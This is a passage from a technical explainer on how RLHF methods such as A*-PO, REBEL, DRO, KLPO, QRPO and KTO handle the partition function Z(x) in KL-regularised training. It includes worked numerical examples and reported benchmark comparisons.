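and an average over G samples divides it by G. Beta has dropped out. A smaller beta makes Z(x) astronomically larger, but it multiplies the estimate by almost the same factor, so only the success rate matters. The number of samples has to be well above 1/p. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one good response takes 29 samples if the success rate is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

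Matrenok and colleagues point out that rewards that take only a few values make estimation easier, because one can count how often each value occurs. For rewards of 1 and 0, counting the good responses and putting their share into the formula for Z(x) gives exactly the log-mean-exp estimate, with the same empty groups.

For rewards that follow a normal distribution, they put the need at about 10^40 samples, with a standard deviation of 1 and beta at 0.1. Their derivation starts from the fact that exp(r/beta) then has a lognormal distribution, and approximates the logarithm by a straight line near Z(x). For n samples and a standard deviation of σ, this gives

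> standard deviation of log( Z estimate ) ≈ √( ( exp(σ²/beta²) − 1 ) / n )

The criterion requires n to be about exp(σ²/beta²), which reduces the standard deviation to about 1 nat. Here that is e^100, or 2.7 × 10^43, so the published figure is too low by a factor of about 2,700 by this criterion. The straight-line approximation also holds only when n is far larger than e^100, so the formula doesn't apply to smaller samples.

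With few samples, bias is a bigger problem than noise. The true log Z(x) is 50, but the highest of ten rewards averages about 1.5, so the typical estimate is near 13, with a standard deviation of only about 6. Half of Z(x) comes from responses with rewards above 10, which turn up about once in 10^23 samples. A sample of that size would typically put the estimate within about 0.7 of the true value, so 10^23 is arguably a fairer figure for the number of samples needed than 10^40 or 10^43. Drawing 10^23 samples is just as impossible, so it is still true that nobody should estimate Z(x) this way for such rewards.

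How far the conclusion extends depends on the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation to beta, and on whether rewards stay normally distributed ten standard deviations above the mean. Scores with a fixed maximum can't stay normally distributed that far out. The next table compares reward distributions, all with beta at 0.1. With this beta, a 10% error in Z(x) is about 0.1 nats in log Z(x), or 0.01 in units of reward.

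| Rewards under the reference model | Relative variance of one sample | Samples for a typical error of 10% in Z(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 0, half good | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1 or 0, a tenth good | 9.0 | 900 |
| 1 or 0, one in a thousand good | 914 | 91,000 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.7 | 170 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 8,100 | 810,000 |
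| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 |

### A*-PO estimates the value before training starts

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, turn the estimator into a training method called A*-PO. It has two stages. The first draws N responses to every training prompt from the reference model and computes

> V estimate = beta_1 × log( the average of exp(r/beta_1) over the N responses )

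This estimates the optimal value, beta × log Z(x). The second stage trains the policy on its own responses, one per prompt, by minimising

> ( beta_2 × log-ratio(y) − ( r(x, y) − V estimate ) )²

Unlike DRO's value network, the first stage needs no gradients, and it can run in parallel on fast generation software.

With a single beta, this would be the regression described above. But the experiments, which use N = 8, estimate the value with beta_1 = 0.5 and train with beta_2 = 0.001. On the hard prompt, the optimal value is 0.25 when beta is 0.5 and 0.998 when beta is 0.001. Divided by beta_2, the difference is about 750 nats, so the offset is far too inaccurate to serve as an estimate of the normaliser in the training loss.

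Training works anyway because the policy generates its own training responses, so an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average step. The same is true of the baselines discussed in connection with DRO. Brantley and colleagues show that the offset cancels for log-linear policies, a simple class of models. With beta_2 at 0.001, a log-ratio of 20 also changes the expression inside the square by only 0.02. In practice, then, A*-PO is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed baseline for each prompt, and the estimate mainly reduces noise.

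The larger beta_1 is better suited to this estimate. The estimate approaches the group's average reward as beta_1 grows and the group's highest reward as it shrinks. With beta_1 at 0.5, the average estimate on the hard prompt is 0.21, compared with a true value of 0.25. The error is much smaller than with beta at 0.1 because one lucky response no longer dominates the estimate.

In the main comparison, Brantley and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared A*-PO with methods including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, and REBEL, which fits the difference between two rewards. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. A*-PO's time includes the first stage.

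| | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | KL from reference model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2 | 55.9 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6 | 56.9 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2 | 56.3 |

A*-PO clearly saves time, but its gain in accuracy isn't clear, because a score near 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, and another method scored slightly higher on MATH500 with the two smaller models. GRPO also used only two responses per prompt, so its group average was noisy. On a test with much longer responses, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, and A*-PO's average accuracy was about the same as PPO's (21.6% and 21.5%).

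Accuracy in the first stage did matter. When Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 on the 3-billion-parameter model, the reward during training rose almost steadily with N, while the MATH500 score levelled off at about N = 8. We would expect the same from a better baseline, so this result doesn't show that the policy needs an accurate normaliser.

The theory assumes a lower limit p on the reference model's success rate, and bounds the error in the estimated value by beta/p times the error in the observed success rate. The proof uses the mean value theorem, but the slope of the curve can exceed beta/p if the observed rate falls below p. For example, if beta is 0.1 and none of the responses to the hard prompt succeeds, the bound is 0.10 but the actual error is 0.77. The bound holds, up to a factor of two, once the number of responses N is large enough for the observed rate to be at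 least half the true one. Eight responses to a prompt with a 10% success rate don't guarantee that.

### Training on older responses

The cancellation that protects A*-PO fails when the training responses come from a different policy. This is common in large systems, where some machines generate responses with an older copy of the policy while others train the new one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) adapts A*-PO to this setting in a method called OAPL. OAPL uses the older copy as the reference model, and uses the same group of responses to estimate the normaliser and to train the policy. It periodically replaces the older copy with the current policy and discards the old responses.

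On three mathematics competitions, OAPL beat a version of GRPO that corrects for the age of the responses, even though OAPL updated its older copy only every 50 steps. For programming, Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt, removed the prompts with no correct response, and trained for about 400 updates before generating a second, smaller set. The model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. It used about 200,000 training responses, while DeepCoder used 650,000. They reported the best of four checkpoints, and the two training processes differed in many ways, so the result shows that the whole method is efficient but not how much the offset contributed.

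OAPL also uses two betas. For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues searched over 1 and 5 for beta_1, which is used in the estimate, and over 0.01 and 0.001 for the beta in the loss. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, an exact estimate is 0.16 with beta_1 at 1 and 0.11 with beta_1 at 5. Both are close to the average reward of 0.10 and far below the optimal value for the training loss, which is above 0.97. In effect, the mathematics runs used something very like a mean-reward baseline.

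### Using the mean reward instead

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with the average reward itself in place of beta × log Z(x). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives an identity that shows exactly what this leaves out. Averaging the optimal log-ratios over the reference model's responses and rearranging gives

> beta × log Z(x) = the reference model's mean reward + beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt)

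On the hard prompt, this is 0.77 = 0.10 + 0.67, and on the easy prompt it is 0.93 = 0.50 + 0.43. The omitted KL term is small only when beta is large, because the optimal policy then stays close to the reference model.

With the mean as the offset, the targets on the hard prompt are +9 for good responses and −1 for bad ones. Meeting the first would multiply the probability of good responses by about 8,100. No policy can do that, so training has to settle for the closest fit whose probabilities add up to one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what that fit is when samples are unlimited. It is the exact optimum of a different objective, which subtracts a second penalty as well as the usual one:

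> mean reward − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c × χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. It penalises large increases in probability much more than the KL divergence does. The rewards determine the weight c, so developers don't choose it. For binary rewards and small beta, c is about p × (1 − p)/2. Moving all the probability onto good responses gives a chi-squared divergence of 1 on the easy prompt and 9 on the hard one, so the penalty mainly slows progress on hard prompts.

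Solving their equations for the running example gives a success rate of 99.7% on the easy prompt and 75% on the hard one, while the optimal policy would exceed 99.9% on both. In Moonshot's approach, the updated policy becomes the reference model for the next round. A second round starting from 75% would raise the success rate on the hard prompt above 99.9%, so the wrong offset mostly slows early progress.

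In return, the mean is much less noisy. For a bad response to the hard prompt in a group of eight, the estimated normaliser gives a target of 0 if the other seven responses are also bad and −7.92 if one of them is good. The mean reward gives 0 and −1.25 in the same two cases. When one response is good, the mean's target is further from the true target of −7.70, but a single lucky response no longer determines whether training pushes the other seven down hard or leaves them alone.

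Xu and colleagues' error bounds show the same trade-off. With fewer than around 1/p samples, where p is the success rate, the estimated normaliser's error can be as large as 1/beta nats. Above that number, its squared error falls roughly as (1 − p)/(p × n), for n samples. The estimated normaliser gives faster progress per round than the mean when samples are unlimited, but with few samples and a low success rate, the mean has the smaller error relative to its own, more modest target.

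In tests on mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1 and 16 responses per prompt, training remained stable with the mean reward as the offset. With the estimated normaliser, it was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger beta. With beta at 0.01, one success in a group of 16 would change the target for the 15 failed responses from 0 to −197 under the estimated normaliser, and to −12.5 under the mean.

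The mean-reward method also did well compared with other algorithms. The scores are average percentages on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed to be more stable.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Mean reward, worst setting of beta | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Mean reward, best setting of beta | 19.6 | 44.0 |

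Even the worst setting beat GRPO on both models, though GSPO tied with the best setting on the larger one. This is the most direct evidence on the choice of offset, and it favours the offset further from the true normaliser. But it comes from groups of 16 responses, and nobody has shown that the estimated normaliser would still be unstable with several hundred responses per prompt, where the theory favours it.

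### Paying for the responses

Estimating an offset for each prompt requires generating and scoring responses, which matters less the longer the estimate can be reused. If the reference model is frozen, one group of responses per prompt is enough for all of training. In the A*-PO experiments on MATH, the first stage used 60,000 responses. The second stage made 25 passes over 7,500 prompts and used 187,500, while GRPO with two responses per prompt used 375,000. Developers can also try a different beta without generating anything, by averaging the saved rewards again. If they change the reward function, they have to score the saved responses again. If the reference model changes, as it does in OAPL and the Kimi method, the old estimates no longer apply and each prompt needs a new group.

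Even one response can take a lot of resources to generate when the policy acts as an agent. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* describes episodes that last minutes and include calls to outside tools, and cites the burden of sampling several responses per prompt as a reason to find a method that needs only one.

When the total number of responses is fixed, sampling more per prompt also means training on fewer prompts. With 80,000 responses, a developer can train on 10,000 prompts with eight responses each or 1,250 prompts with 64 each. The larger groups would almost remove the bias on prompts like the hard one, but the training data would cover only an eighth as many prompts. They would help very little on prompts like the easy one, where eight responses already give an estimate within about 0.1 nats on average. Sampling more heavily only where success is rare would be a sensible compromise,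 but sampling until one response is good would bias the estimate. On the hard prompt, the estimated success rate would average 26% instead of the true 10%.

Removing prompts with no good response has a similar effect. Brantley and colleagues found that it cut A*-PO's training time by 28% with N = 8 and didn't hurt the MATH500 score, and Ritter and colleagues did the same in their programming experiment. But with eight responses, the filter would remove 43% of prompts as hard as the one in the example, even though the model can sometimes solve them. It also reverses the bias for the prompts that remain. Their average estimate of log Z(x) is 8.18, about 0.5 nats too high, whereas the average without the filter is 3 nats too low. The filter may well be worth using, since an error of 0.5 is much smaller than one of 7.70. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* explicitly assumes that the data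 hasn't been filtered by outcome, so its identities don't carry over to data that has.

Estimating the normaliser from several responses helps little with logged feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single chatbot response. With only one response, the estimate of log Z(x) is r/beta, so the target log-ratio is r/beta − r/beta = 0 and the policy never moves. The logged response may also come from an older model or a person, in which case it isn't a sample from the reference model. Developers can generate new responses to the logged prompt, but the original user won't be available to rate them. They would need a reward model that scores responses on the same scale as the users' labels, and that model would then supply most of the training signal. KTO's estimate from mismatched responses has faults, but it requires no new responses or scores.

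## Can the normaliser be cancelled or computed exactly?

Sampling gives a poor estimate of log Z(x) when the reference model rarely succeeds. Developers with at least two scored responses to a prompt can avoid the estimate by using the difference between two scores, so that Z(x) cancels as in DPO. Developers with a reward model can instead replace each reward with the response's rank among the reference model's responses, because the normaliser for ranks has an exact formula.

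### Fitting the difference between two rewards

For the optimal policy, every reward equals the implied reward plus beta × log Z(x). Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, write this equation for two responses to the same prompt and subtract, which removes the normaliser. They then fit what remains by least squares:

> REBEL loss = the average, over pairs, of ( [ r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ] − beta × [ log-ratio(y1) − log-ratio(y2) ] )²

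A policy with zero loss on every possible pair is the optimal policy. If all the log-ratio differences match the reward differences divided by beta, each log-ratio equals r/beta plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Because the probabilities must add up to one, this number is −log Z(x). But real datasets contain only a few of the possible pairs, so REBEL shares DPO's weakness that both responses in a pair can become less likely.

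REBEL normally runs in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the updated policy becomes the reference model for the next round. Gao and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with three sizes of Pythia model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. PPO's result on the largest model comes from another group's experiment.

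| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, fixed dataset | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| DPO, new responses | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The most informative comparison is with DPO on new responses, because both methods used a reward model to judge pairs that the policy had written. DPO used only which response in each pair won, while REBEL also used the size of the reward gap. REBEL led by 7 to 8 points, though it moved slightly further from the reference model.

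The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the same training pairs, one round of REBEL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.9% for DPO. Their Arena-Hard scores were within a point of each other. A second round raised REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score to 50.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5% to 30.4%.

### DRO's loss as a variance

DRO leads to the same loss from a different starting point. It trains a second network, V(x), to stand in for beta × log Z(x). An appendix to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* removes this network by giving V its best possible value for the current policy. Let h be the part of the reward that the implied reward doesn't account for:

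> h(y) = r(x, y) − beta × log-ratio(y)

For the optimal policy, h equals beta × log Z(x) for every response to a prompt. On the easy prompt in the running example, h is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 for a good response and 0 + 0.93 = 0.93 for a bad one.

DRO's loss is half the average of (h − V)², and the best V is the mean of h over the responses to the prompt. With that choice, the loss becomes

> ½ × the variance of h over responses to the same prompt

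Training then only has to make h equal for all responses to a prompt, without knowing the level at which they should be equal.

A single response can't reveal a variance, but two can. If h1 and h2 come from two independent draws and m is the mean of h, then

> average of (h1 − h2)² = 2 × (average of h²) − 2 × m² = 2 × (variance of h)

The DRO loss is therefore a quarter of the average of (h1 − h2)². (The appendix has a half instead, which changes only the size of the training steps.) The difference h1 − h2 equals the difference in rewards minus beta times the difference in log-ratios, and REBEL squares this same quantity.

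The appendix also links this loss to IPO (identity preference optimisation), a pairwise method that uses only which response in each pair won. Replacing the reward difference with the constant 1 gives IPO's loss. The table compares each method's target log-ratio gap when beta is 0.1 and the judge always picks the response with the higher reward.

| | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of 1 and 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
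| Optimal policy | 10 | 2 |
| REBEL, or DRO with two responses | 10 | 2 |
| IPO | 10 | 10 |
| DPO | No limit | No limit |

DPO can also learn the correct gaps, but only if the judge picks the better response 73% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

### When each response answers a different prompt

Datasets of single responses don't offer two responses to the same prompt. The same appendix therefore proposes DRO-P, which has no value network and uses the variance of h across a batch of different prompts. This variance has two parts:

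> variance across the batch = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' means

Only the first part belongs in the loss. For the optimal policy, the first part is zero and the second is the variance of beta × log Z(x), which is zero only if every prompt has the same normaliser. In a batch split evenly between the easy and hard prompts, h would be 0.93 for responses to the easy prompt and 0.77 for responses to the hard one. DRO-P would treat this difference as an error and push the probabilities of the easy prompt's responses up and those of the hard prompt's responses down, even though the policy was already optimal.

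DRO-P thus relies on the same assumption that *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* criticises in KTO. The assumption is more harmful in DRO-P, because a wrong offset can reverse the direction of a training step. The paper reports that DRO-P beat the starting model but did worse than DRO with a value network, though it gives no figures for DRO-P.

### Profiling the normaliser

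*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* develops the same idea into a method called KLPO. Its reference model is the copy of the policy that generated the training data. Statisticians call the technique profiling: for each candidate policy, they set an unknown constant to the value that fits best. The best-fitting offset is the mean of h, which works out as

> offset = the reference model's mean reward + beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

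The true value of beta × log Z(x) has the same formula, with the optimal policy in place of π. Profiling replaces the unknown optimal policy with the current one, so the offset starts at the mean reward, which is too low, and becomes exact when the policy reaches the optimum.

With several responses to one prompt, a developer computes h for each, subtracts the mean h and squares the results. For two responses, this is REBEL's loss apart from a constant factor.

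Small groups cause less trouble when the loss subtracts the group's mean than when a developer estimates Z(x) directly. If a group of eight responses to the hard prompt contains no good one, the direct estimate gives them all a target log-ratio of 0, which pulls them away from the correct value of −7.70 if training has already reached it. With the mean subtracted, the loss is zero when the eight log-ratios are equal, so it leaves them at −7.70. On average, the variance within a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the full variance, so a small group shrinks the loss without moving its minimum.

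With a group of one, the factor is zero. The mean of h is then h itself, so the loss is zero for every policy. To train on single responses at this level, KLPO would need another source of information about the normaliser, such as a network that predicts it.

### Working token by token

KLPO avoids groups by applying the formula to each token instead of the whole response. The options are the possible next tokens, and a token's reward is its advantage: how much choosing it changes the final reward that the reference model would earn on average. Advantages average zero over the reference model's own choices, so the mean-reward part of the offset disappears:

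> offset after a given piece of text = beta × KL( π_ref's next-token probabilities ‖ π's next-token probabilities )

Both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so software can compute this divergence exactly.

The advantage itself is still unknown, and estimating it would normally require another network. KLPO uses the response's final reward, R, in its place. The training step for each token is

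> ( R − beta × the token's log-ratio ) × ( ∇ log π(token) − the average of ∇ log π over π_ref's possible next tokens )

The second bracket averages to zero over the reference model's choices, so the earlier text's contribution to R cancels on average. Random variation in the rest of the response adds noise but no bias. One response per prompt is enough to give the correct step on average.

Storing the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would take a lot of space. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that one extra token, drawn independently from the reference model at each position, can replace the average without introducing bias. Reusing the response's own token would make the second bracket zero, for the same reason that a group of one provides no training signal.

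However, the token-level method targets a different policy. Suppose the reference model starts half its responses with A and half with B. Responses that start with A are equally likely to earn 1 or 0, and those that start with B always earn 0.5. Neither opening has an advantage, so the token-level target keeps them equally likely. With beta at 0.1, the response-level optimum would start with A 98.7% of the time, because the policy can learn to produce the A responses that earn 1. A second round of training would mostly remove this difference. The new reference model would almost always earn 1 after A, so the token-level target would start with A 99.3% of the time.

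The case for KLPO rests on proofs, since the paper leaves large-scale experiments to future work. In principle, the method could learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses if the developer had stored the deployed model's token probabilities. But users choose which responses to rate, so the data wouldn't meet the proofs' assumption that responses aren't filtered by outcome.

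### Ranks have a known normaliser

Z(x) is hard to compute because it depends on how the reference model's rewards are distributed, which differs between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues get around this in quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) by changing the reward so that its distribution is always the same. The new reward is

> rank(x, y) = the share of the reference model's responses to x whose reward is no higher than r(x, y)

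A response with a rank of 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the reference model would write for the same prompt.

If there are no ties, the ranks of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The responses with ranks up to 0.3, for example, are the worst 30%, so the chance of drawing one of them is 30%. The same argument works for any other level, which is the definition of a uniform distribution. The normaliser is the average of exp(rank/beta), so it becomes a simple integral:

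> Z = the integral, for t from 0 to 1, of exp(t/beta) = beta × ( exp(1/beta) − 1 )

This value is the same for every prompt. With beta at 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and log Z is 7.70. QRPO puts it into the regression on single responses:

> QRPO loss = the average, over responses, of ( rank(x, y) − beta × log Z − beta × log-ratio(y) )²

The −1 in the formula for Z is negligible for the values of beta used in practice, so the software uses beta × log Z = 1 + beta × log(beta). The table shows the resulting targets when beta is 0.1.

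| Rank | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | +2.30 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | +1.30 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | A fifteenth as likely |
| 0.10 | −6.70 | About 1/800 as likely |

Only responses in the top 23% become more likely. With beta at 0.01, only the top 5% do.

### Estimating a rank instead of Z

QRPO still needs samples from the reference model, but it uses them to estimate ranks. Before training starts, the developer generates n responses to each prompt, scores them and saves the scores. A training response's estimated rank is the share of saved scores that are no higher than its own. This is an ordinary proportion, so the estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of

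> √( rank × (1 − rank) / n )

With ten saved scores, the standard deviation is at most 0.16, or 1.6 nats in the target log-ratio when beta is 0.1. The earlier estimate of log Z(x) from ten normally distributed rewards was about 37 nats too low. A rank is much easier to estimate because a rare, very high reward counts as only one response out of n.

A smaller beta makes the error in nats larger. When beta is 0.001, an error of 0.16 in the rank changes the target log-ratio by 160 nats.

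### Ties and binary rewards

The formula for Z fails when many responses have the same reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, every good response has a rank of 1, and every bad one has a rank equal to the reference model's failure rate, which is 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.9 on the hard one. On the hard prompt, the uniform formula would give bad responses a target of +1.30, so training would push both good and bad responses towards higher probability.

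For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues fall back on the counting method described earlier, applied to ranks. The normaliser then differs between prompts again and has to be estimated. They didn't test this version.

Even with the correct Z, ranks work poorly for binary rewards. On the hard prompt, a good response's rank is only 0.1 higher than a bad one's, because 90% of responses fail and a bad response ties with all of them. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy for ranks would succeed 99.3% of the time on the easy prompt but only 23% of the time on the hard one. The optimal policy for the original rewards would succeed on the hard prompt 99.96% of the time.

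Ties could also matter for test pass rates, which QRPO treats as continuous. If 80% of the reference model's programs fail every test, another program that fails every test has a rank of 0.8. With beta at 0.1, QRPO would make that program more likely.

### How ranks change the goal

Ranks remove differences in how generously a judge scores different prompts. Adding 0.5 to every reward for a prompt, or doubling every reward, changes no ranks. But ranks also remove information about quality. If all the reference model's responses to a prompt are poor, the best of them still has a rank near 1. If their rewards all fall between 0.80 and 0.82, QRPO separates the best from the worst as strongly as it would if the rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

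QRPO, which Matrenok and colleagues describe as learning from absolute rewards, trains on one response at a time but ranks each one against other responses to the same prompt. Those other responses also need scores, so QRPO can't learn directly from a user's thumbs-up on a single answer.

When rewards are ranks, QRPO's optimal policy is close to best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here N is 1/beta + 1, so a beta of 0.1 corresponds to best-of-11. At that beta, the average rank would be 0.90 under QRPO's optimal policy and 0.92 under best-of-11 sampling. As the policy improves, more of its responses outrank everything the reference model wrote, and these all get the same top rank. The suggested remedy is to update the reference model and recompute the ranks.

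Developers can also apply any function f to the ranks before training. The normaliser is then the integral of exp(f(t)/beta) from 0 to 1, which they can compute once and use for every prompt. Taking the logarithm of the rank gives Z = beta/(beta + 1) and makes the optimal policy match best-of-N sampling exactly, though it performed slightly worse in preliminary tests. Another choice of f gives the rewards a normal distribution.

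### QRPO on programming problems

The programming experiment used LeetCode problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Matrenok and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 training problems. These solutions served both as training examples and as the reference responses used to compute the ranks. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for response length.

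| | Average share of tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO's lead over DPO is uncertain. The final test used only about 110 problems, and the reported error margins of 1 to 2 points come from sampling the same trained models repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs.

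Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's result to information that the other methods lose when they turn pass rates into preferences. REBEL doesn't fit this explanation well, because it uses the size of the difference in pass rates and still did worse than DPO, which uses only which response won. However, Matrenok and colleagues ran REBEL for a single round, and its designers meant it to run for several.

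### QRPO on chat

The chat experiments used two models trained on two datasets, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Each method had the same tuning budget and 225 training runs in total across the experiments. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
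| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, but it never led SimPO by more than 2.8 points. It needed only one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1, so the Magpie-Air results came from a binary signal of whether each training response scored at least as well as one response from the reference model.

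These results provide little evidence about the value of an exact normaliser. The chat runs used betas between 0.0003 and 0.003, for which beta × log Z lies between 0.983 and 0.998. Replacing it with 1 would barely change the steps for most responses. On Magpie-Air, a response with an estimated rank of 0 starts with more than 50 times the weight of one with a rank of 1, so training mostly lowers the probability of losing responses.

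It also pushes them towards targets they can't realistically reach. With beta at 0.0003, the target log-ratio for a rank of 0 is about −3,300. In a 200-token response, each token would have to become roughly 17 million times less likely.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that such small betas give little control over where the probability goes. On a dataset of pairs, both the better and the worse responses became less likely for betas from 0.0001 to 0.01. The model improved quickly at first, then deteriorated sharply. With beta at 0.1, the better responses became more likely and the worse ones less likely. This matches the theory, since their average ranks, 0.91 and 0.45, were on either side of the 0.77 threshold. The exact formula works as intended at a beta of 0.1, but the best chat results came from 0.0003.

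### More reference responses, and length

When the reference model generated the training data, the trained Llama model's reward rose steadily with the number of reference responses, but when the data came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses did nearly as well as many. Most of the stronger model's responses outrank almost everything the reference model generates, so a few comparisons are enough to place them near the top.

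QRPO and REBEL also showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO. For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared each response's implied reward with how much longer it was than the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Longer responses had higher implied rewards under DPO and SimPO, but QRPO and REBEL showed little such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's scores already correct for length to some extent, and that turning the scores into preferences loses this correction. The difference is unlikely to come from how the methods handle the normaliser, because REBEL and DPO both cancel it.

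Less length bias in the implied reward doesn't guarantee short answers. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model trained with QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before the length adjustment and 49.8% after it, which suggests its responses were long.

Matrenok and colleagues didn't include KTO or DRO, the two main alternatives for learning from single responses, in their experiments. They excluded KTO because it departs from the usual RLHF objective and had done worse than DPO in earlier tests, and DRO because it needs a second network and has no public code. Whether a known normaliser works better than a learned one therefore remains untested.

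## Do unpaired labels work as well as pairwise comparisons?

KTO usually performs about as well with unpaired labels as DPO does with pairs. The first experiments, from 2024, favoured KTO. In later comparisons by other groups, the better method depends on the model, the test and any earlier fine-tuning. Most of these experiments split pairs to get KTO's labels, so both methods learned from the same judgements. Those experiments are weaker evidence about how KTO performs when people label single responses.

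### The first comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, four from the Pythia family and three from Meta's first Llama family. They combined three datasets for training: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons; OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written and ranked by volunteers; and SHP, which contains Reddit replies ranked by votes. For KTO, they split each pair into a good example and a bad one. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with responses from the dataset on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

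When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. When neither did, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the choice of method matters, but parameter count alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the largest Pythia model is bigger than the smallest Llama.

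Response length probably contributed to KTO's lead on the models without fine-tuning. DPO made those models ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO left the average length about the same, and the judge's instructions favoured concise responses. Since developers normally fine-tune first, the comparison on fine-tuned models, where the two methods were close, is more useful.

A simpler method, a version of PPO trained on the fixed dataset with rewards of +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama. Binary labels can therefore be enough even without KTO's loss, although this version of PPO was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

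KTO had a clearer lead when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The last column shows a run in which KTO used only one response from each pair.

| | Starting model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
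| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the test used only 200 questions. But without GSM8K, KTO's lead in the average score falls from 3.8 points to 1.8. KTO also did worse than DPO on TydiQA.

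DPO barely improved on the starting model, possibly because its settings didn't suit this dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for every method. They also report that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, so the shared rate may have worsened KTO's results too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the methods compare when each uses its best settings.

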